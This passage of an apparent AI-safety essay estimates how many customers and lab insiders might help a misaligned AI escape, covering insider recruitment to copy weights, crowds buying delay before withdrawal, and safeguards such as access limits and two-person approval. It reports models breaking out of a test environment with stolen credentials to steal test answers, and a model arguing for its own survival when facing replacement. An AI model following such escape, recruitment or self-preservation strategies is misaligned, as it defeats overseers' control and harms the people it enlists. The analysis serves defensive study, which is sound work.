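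Blake Lemoine's case offers a rough check. He was one believer among the several hundred Google staff who had talked with LaMDA, or about 0.3%, which matches the product of the first three shares in the high column. The true rate is probably well below the high column, because people remember a case like his and nobody keeps a list of the AI models that no employee tried to defend. Lemoine also acted openly, and a misaligned AI would ask for much more than that. But his case is a reason not to dismiss the high column as absurd.

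### When numbers matter and when position does

An insider who raises an AI's chance of success by one percentage point helps it as much as 10,000 members of the public who each raise it by one in a million. The public can help even less with some jobs. If the AI needs someone to copy its weights out of a building, all 22,000 petitioners add nothing unless one of them works there.

A crowd is more useful for money, votes and delay. If everyone who signed the GPT-4o petition gave $20 a month, the price of the subscription many of them already paid for, they would raise about $5.3 million a year. That would pay for lawyers, advertising and a fair amount of computing. Votes are harder to use because the supporters are scattered. Even if a third of 800,000 users lived in the United States and could vote, the 435 congressional districts would have an average of only about 600 each.

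Delay may be the most valuable thing a crowd could give a misaligned AI. When a company suspects one of its models of something serious but can't prove it, it might wait another week before withdrawing the model if it expects angry customers and a lawsuit. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025 after users complained. An AI that was close to escaping might need only a week, and the crowd could give it that time without believing in AI takeover or knowing that anything was wrong.

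### The people on the other side

An AI looking for allies in 2026 would have found that most of the public wanted the technology to slow down. In February, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). When YouGov (2026) asked around the start of June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said too quickly, and 1% of all adults said too slowly. A Fox News poll of registered voters put the share who want more speed at 6%, though its question was about the use of AI.

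Concern about AI has grown since 2021 but not steadily. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. Over the same five years, the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Gallup (2026), polling with Bentley University, found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Semafor reports from the same survey that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good.

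Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. Someone who fears AI's effect on jobs can still be devoted to one chatbot, so the same person may be counted both as wary of AI and as devoted to a chatbot.

The number of opponents needs the same discount as the number of supporters. Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast is the weakest form of opposition, and most of the 63% who say so will never go further. Many of them are worried about jobs or privacy and have not thought about an AI seeking power. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. This finding is more relevant because legislators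 can act on it without voters having to do more than vote.

Opposition inside the companies matters more to an AI that needs an insider. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, reprints in *Import AI 467*. The signers warn that AI development could soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing that development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

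The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By Trask's staff counts, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed on the first day, about 4% overall. So about 1,100 people at these three companies publicly stated their concern within a day, more than the middle estimate of 788 who might privately sympathise with an AI successor.

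Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake because some people belong to both groups. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the statement and hopes for a future among "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Dan Faggella, who does not work at a lab, wants AI to be a worthy successor to humanity. He praised the statement as a move toward the middle, between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI. Successionists who care which AI inherits the world have good reason to want time to choose.

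Signers may not be typical of AI researchers either. In a survey of 4,260 researchers, most of them at universities, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and another 4% named alignment and control (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). However, the survey took place in mid-2024, two years before the statement, and fewer than one in ten of those invited completed it. Someone could also be very worried about losing control of AI and still name criminals as their greatest worry.

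A copy of the list of signers that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 entries, and nearly a quarter of them (267) are anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. If so many people hide their names when their employers support the cause, an employee who sided with an AI would surely be even more careful.

Jacob Coxon, who is on that list, spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September he resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026). Two colleagues who stayed backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee,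 the more concerned they are", in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes.

Coxon took about six weeks to go from signing a statement, on the second rung, to giving up his job, on the fourth. One publicised resignation among 1,324 signers is less than 0.1%. The insider table's lowest figure for people who act and then accept real loss is 1%, over ten times as high. Other signers may have left without saying why, and six weeks is a short time. Still, if so few signers resigned over a danger that many of them believe could kill their families, the middle figure of 3% for an AI's supporters is probably too high.

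In an election these opponents cancel out supporters one for one, but in a secret operation the chance of success is multiplied by each colleague's chance of not reporting it. If ten colleagues could see an insider's theft and each had a 20% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that nobody would is 0.8^10, or about 11%. That would cut the table's middle result from 0.07 to below 0.01. The reduction doesn't apply to an insider who can act alone at a keyboard.

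### Whether visible support backfires

A visible following might prompt more people to act against an AI than for it. Suppose that news of a campaign to free an AI reaches 10,000 randomly chosen Americans. Based on Pew's February figures, about 6,300 of them think AI is advancing too quickly and 200 think it is advancing too slowly. If the news led 1% of the 6,300 to act against the campaign, for example by writing to a legislator, that would be 63 people. Nearly a third of the 200 would have to act in support to match them.

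No experiment has tested this, and the best evidence of a backlash concerns AI systems' own conduct. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so they could steal the answers to a test. The statement on pacing followed within days. Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) cited such break-ins when he backed it and called for mandatory rules. State legislators called similar incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), support for a slowdown had spread from sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres to the labs' own co-founders and chief scientists.

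The statement was probably in preparation before the break-in became public, so the incident may have added signatures without prompting the statement. But OpenAI acted directly on the model. It deactivated the unreleased prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have done better to fail the test.

Human supporters have provoked milder reactions. An Oklahoma legislator mentioned marriages to AI companions when he argued against AI personhood, and some OpenAI staff were openly contemptuous of the GPT-4o campaign. But the protest of August 2025 worked, and a visible movement can show a lonely sympathiser that others agree. Campaigners also choose their audience, and in a forum for people with AI companions the ratio of 63 to 2 might well be reversed.

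The arithmetic also wrongly counts everyone who dislikes the pace of AI as hostile to an AI's cause. The AIMS surveys found that many Americans favour legal rights for sentient AIs, and even more favour a ban on creating them. A campaign against cruelty to AIs could win over some of the people who most want to slow the companies down, though it would probably lose nearly all of them if it sought power for an AI.

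A cautious AI would have reason to keep its supporters quiet, or to let them campaign as customers rather than as its allies. It would have even more reason to approach insiders privately, since a private conversation provokes no opposition unless someone reports it. The lack of a large pro-AI movement is mildly reassuring about how many votes and how much money an AI could get from supporters, but it is almost no evidence about whether insiders would help it.

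### Mistakes in the count

Posts are easy to collect but are a poor measure of how many supporters there are, because one person can post many times. The #keep4o posts that Wu gathered average about ten per account, so counting each post as a supporter would make the estimate's starting figure about ten times too high.

Attachment to an AI is also easily mistaken for willingness to harm others. Someone may accept a loss for an AI but refuse to inflict one on other people, so the estimate for a harmful job must also be multiplied by the share who would do it. If one in ten of the eleven people in the GPT-4o example would do such a job, about one is left. People who make sacrifices for a cause may be less willing than average to do harm, because many of them support the cause out of concern for others.

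The subtlest mistake is to multiply shares of the whole population as if they were independent. Suppose 3% of a company's staff sympathise with an AI and 10% have access to its weights. If the two are unrelated, 0.3% of staff are in both groups. If people with access are three times as likely to sympathise as staff overall, because they talk to unreleased models all day, the figure is 0.9%. If careful screening has made them a third as likely, it is 0.1%. At the labs, position and opinion seem to be related, since Marks reports more concern among senior staff and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed the statement. That may mean fewer potential allies in the most powerful jobs, though a junior engineer can also have access to the weights.

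The 7% chance in the insider example assumes that each employee decides independently, but friends on a team may come to a belief together. A company could then go years with no employee who sides with an AI and suddenly have five. Those five could vouch for one another and, if they work on the same team, approve each other's requests.

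## Reducing the risk without treating supporters as enemies

A company has little control over what its customers and staff believe, but it can control how it retires its models, how those models talk to people and who can copy their weights. Most supporters of an AI want to keep a product they like, or want kinder treatment for something that might suffer. Treating them as conspirators would be unfair to nearly all of them, and it might convince a few that they had to act in secret.

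### Retiring a model

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it went on to use heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each retiring model and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including the loss to users who value a particular model and the chance that models have interests of their own. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when facing replacement, and it misbehaved when the testers left it no ethical way to do so. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will give models less reason to resist, and they might also give models less reason to ask users for help.

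Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it and developers can apply for access. Anthropic did not promise this for other models, because the cost of running models grows roughly in line with their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight retirements between January and November 2026, so keeping them all available would have meant running eight old models instead of one.

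| Model | Notice given | Retirement date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

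The table makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should because the notice periods cover different users. Anthropic's 60-day minimum covers the platforms that developers use, while OpenAI's 15 days applied to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI gave developers about three months' warning before removing the last text versions of GPT-4o. Users who are attached to a model mostly talk to it in the company's own app, where Anthropic has been less clear about retirements. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* describes Sonnet 4.5 disappearing from some people's menus before they knew of any retirement date.

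Longer notice gives people time to test a replacement, save their conversations and say goodbye, but it also gives a campaign time to organise and gives anyone tempted to do something drastic a deadline. Notice alone would not have satisfied GPT-4o's supporters. Wu found that nearly half of the posts asking for a fairer transition also complained that nothing equivalent was on offer. Still, OpenAI could easily have been more tactful. Its presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5.

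Continued access satisfies attached users best, but it exposes them to an old model's faults for longer. Opus 3 was an easy case, because Anthropic considered it the company's most aligned model when it came out. Keeping GPT-4o would have meant offering the people most attached to it a model that had led to lawsuits.

Storing a retired model's weights is cheap and lets the company bring the model back later. Tessera and Janus (2025), writing for the research group Anima Labs, argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring a model is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Storing the weights answers much of that objection, but users still can't talk to the model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promises as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but he still wanted some practical form of access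 to old models. Stored weights can also be stolen, and the promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company does.

Publishing the model's weights would please everyone who wants it back, and the company would pay nothing to run it, but the company could never undo the decision. Anthropic seems wary of this option. In July 2026 it was the only major lab that had not signed an industry letter on open weights, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*.

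### Giving way to a campaign

The campaign continued after OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025. Posting picked up again whenever the model changed, peaked around its final retirement, and gradually declined after OpenAI kept to its decision.

This may not be evidence that concessions teach people to push, because OpenAI gave its users other reasons to stay angry, such as the routing. The concession seems to have satisfied the larger group of ordinary customers. A campaign that has lost for good usually fades, whether or not it won something earlier.

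The petitions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how supporters can use a company's promises to put pressure on it. *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* asked the company to respect the model's earliest possible retirement date and the 60 days' notice. It also asked for permanent legacy status or an open release, and said that Anthropic had promised to try to bring old models back, though the company had said only that it hoped to. Anthropic kept to the retirement date and the notice period, and recommended that developers move to Sonnet 5.5.

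A company could give users less reason to pressure it by deciding in advance what happens to every retired model. If every model gets the same notice and storage, users gain nothing extra by campaigning for one. Anthropic's exception for Opus 3, which it describes as beloved by many users, works against this. Later models could also learn from it the lesson that Adele Lopez feared they would learn from GPT-4o's return.

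Giving users notice before withdrawing a model is dangerous when the company suspects that the model is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model has a 0.5% chance of escaping on each day it stays in use. The risk is about 7% over 15 days and about 26% over 60 days. If users' objections could stop the company from withdrawing the model, the decision would rest with people who talk to the model every day.

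Companies can still act quickly when they have to. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Claude Marketplaces, a website for Claude users, Anthropic could not sort people by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They returned on 1 July. But few people can have grown attached to such new models, and the company could blame the government.

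The 60-day promise in Anthropic's schedule has no exception for safety, and adding one now would be easier than inventing one during an emergency. Users could reasonably fear that a company would call a commercial decision a safety decision, so an outside body could review the reasons afterwards, without delaying the shutdown. Legislators who want to protect users could require refunds, an explanation and a copy of each person's conversations, none of which would keep a dangerous model running.

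### Making models less absorbing

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. *Helping people when they need it most* also listed long conversations, where attachment tends to grow, among the things OpenAI still had to fix. That October the company updated the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Despite the reported improvements, the August version scored only 0.507 out of 1 on a new, stricter test of emotional reliance, while the October version scored 0.976, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, and nobody has reported whether the change made users less willing to campaign for the model.

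Many users disliked the result. GPT-4o's supporters called its successors cold, and in January 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses". By then it had added controls that let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth. The lonely users OpenAI worries about most are probably the most likely to turn the warmth up.

Removing a chatbot's warmth may be a mistake. A chatbot can be kind to a widower and encourage him to ring his daughter without telling him that it is afraid of deletion and that only he can help. Developers could train models not to plead their own case to customers. The drawback is that if a model did have interests, this training would hide them. Anthropic's retirement interviews suggest a compromise in which researchers ask a model about its preferences and record the answers, without asking customers to campaign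 for it.

One company's restraint may only send attached users to another. IBTimes UK reports that some of the people who petitioned for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already lost GPT-4o and described Sonnet as the closest thing to it they had found. A government could apply the same rule to every company, but after China did so in July 2026, some Chinese users rebuilt their companions on their own computers, where no company can notice if a conversation turns dangerous.

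### Limiting what one insider can do

Because one well-placed employee can matter more to an AI than thousands of petitioners, the most valuable safeguards are inside the companies. The simplest safeguard is to give fewer people access to the weights and to the systems that restrain a model, and to remove access when a job no longer needs it. This slows research somewhat, and a company with thousands of staff will always have exceptions.

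Requiring a second person to approve any dangerous step helps a great deal if the requester cannot choose that person. Suppose five friends at a lab side with an AI, and 500 employees can approve requests. If the friends can approve each other's requests, the rule won't stop them. If a computer picks the approver at random, the chance of getting one of the other four is 4 in 500, or 0.8%. Approvers who see hundreds of routine requests stop reading them, so companies should keep the rule for a short list of actions. Any one of several people should be able to stop a model alone, in case the person on duty sides with it.

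Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat the models themselves as insider risks. He does not assume that models are malicious, but writes that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He therefore wants companies to limit a model's permissions, keep records that it cannot alter, and place the controls outside it. He also wants an authorised person to be able to pause a model at any point in a task, and no model to be the only check on its own work. Microsoft sells much of the software that would do this, so the advice suits its business, but the reasoning is sound regardless.

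Nadella writes about models and barely mentions the people who might help them, but the records he describes would be useful against recruitment. A model trying to recruit an engineer would probably have to do so in a conversation that the company stores. A reviewer could then find the attempt even if the engineer never reported it. The records would miss a conversation held at home on another company's service.

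These rules do not bind the people who write them. A chief executive who favoured handover could grant an AI more authority openly, or quietly change who approves what. Only a board, a regulator or the law could prevent that.

### Watching conduct and not belief

A company could try to identify believers by scanning its employees' posts for successionist opinions, or by asking job applicants whether they think an AI could have rights. The civil-liberties objection is that people are entitled to be wrong about these moral and political questions, and to argue about them in public. In 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty investigations of US federal employees. Investigators asked about friends, reading and memberships, and people who hadn't betrayed anyone lost their jobs.

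The insider estimate supports the objection. Its middle column has 788 sympathisers at three companies and 0.07 usable allies, or about one ally for every 11,000 sympathisers. Even its high column has only 24 allies among 2,626 sympathisers, so if a test identified sympathisers perfectly, about 99% of the people it flagged would not be usable allies. Testing would also teach others to keep quiet and drive out welfare researchers.

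Customers have even more to lose. OpenAI built its detector of emotional attachment to improve ChatGPT's replies, but its flags could also be used to list more than a million people. Almost all of them have done nothing but talk to a chatbot a lot, and a government that asked for the list would be collecting evidence about their private feelings.

Access rules need not refer to belief. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over a bank's treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Similarly, a lab can refuse to let an engineer copy a model's weights by herself without deciding whether she is a successionist. The rule applies equally to a thief, a foreign spy and an opponent of AI who wants to leak the weights as a protest. It is also fairer to the successionist who follows the rules,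 since she does not have to explain her beliefs.

Even neutral rules can be used to monitor opinions. Stored conversations with a model will contain employees' thoughts about consciousness, religion and their managers. Companies would have to limit who reads them and for what purpose, and look at what someone said only after an action, such as making an unapproved copy, gave them reason to. They could also ask staff to report any request from a model for secret help, and promise not to punish anyone for having listened. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, though it is unclear whether a post welcoming humanity's replacement by machines would count as one.

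### Giving convinced people something lawful to do

When Blake Lemoine's managers rejected his evidence that LaMDA was sentient, Google could have offered him an outside reviewer and a published reply. He might not have accepted the reply, but the next employee who reached the same conclusion would have known where to take it.

Welfare research gives concerned people a question to work on, and it also gives campaigners material for their arguments. *Save Claude Sonnet 4.5* cites Anthropic's own research on emotion-like states inside its models, and argues that affectionate users bring out the calm state in which the model behaves best. *Stop Killing Claude* says a company cannot acknowledge AI feelings and then retire models without an ethical process. It asks Anthropic to publish its proposals, accept comments and hold an ethical review first. Wu likewise argues that companies should consult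 users before a major change, because users know things about a model that benchmarks miss. Anthropic could agree to most of this for an ordinary retirement, as long as the review could not block an urgent withdrawal.

Some of the arguments will be uncomfortable for the companies. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) writes that older Claude models in particular are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. She suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. Since Anthropic says it partly trains models to take retirement more calmly, their answers alone cannot show whether their preferences changed or only the way they talk. Outside researchers could help settle this if companies gave them access to retired models, and that access would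 do more for people like Starlight than a promise to store the models.

Companies should be more careful about giving the model itself an outlet. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed a wish to share its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter. Staff read each essay before posting it, but Anthropic said it would not edit the essays and would set a high bar for vetoing one. That seems harmless for a 2024 model inclined to philosophy. A far more capable model with devoted readers could use the same newsletter to recruit them, so staff should be much quicker to veto any essay that asks readers to do something.
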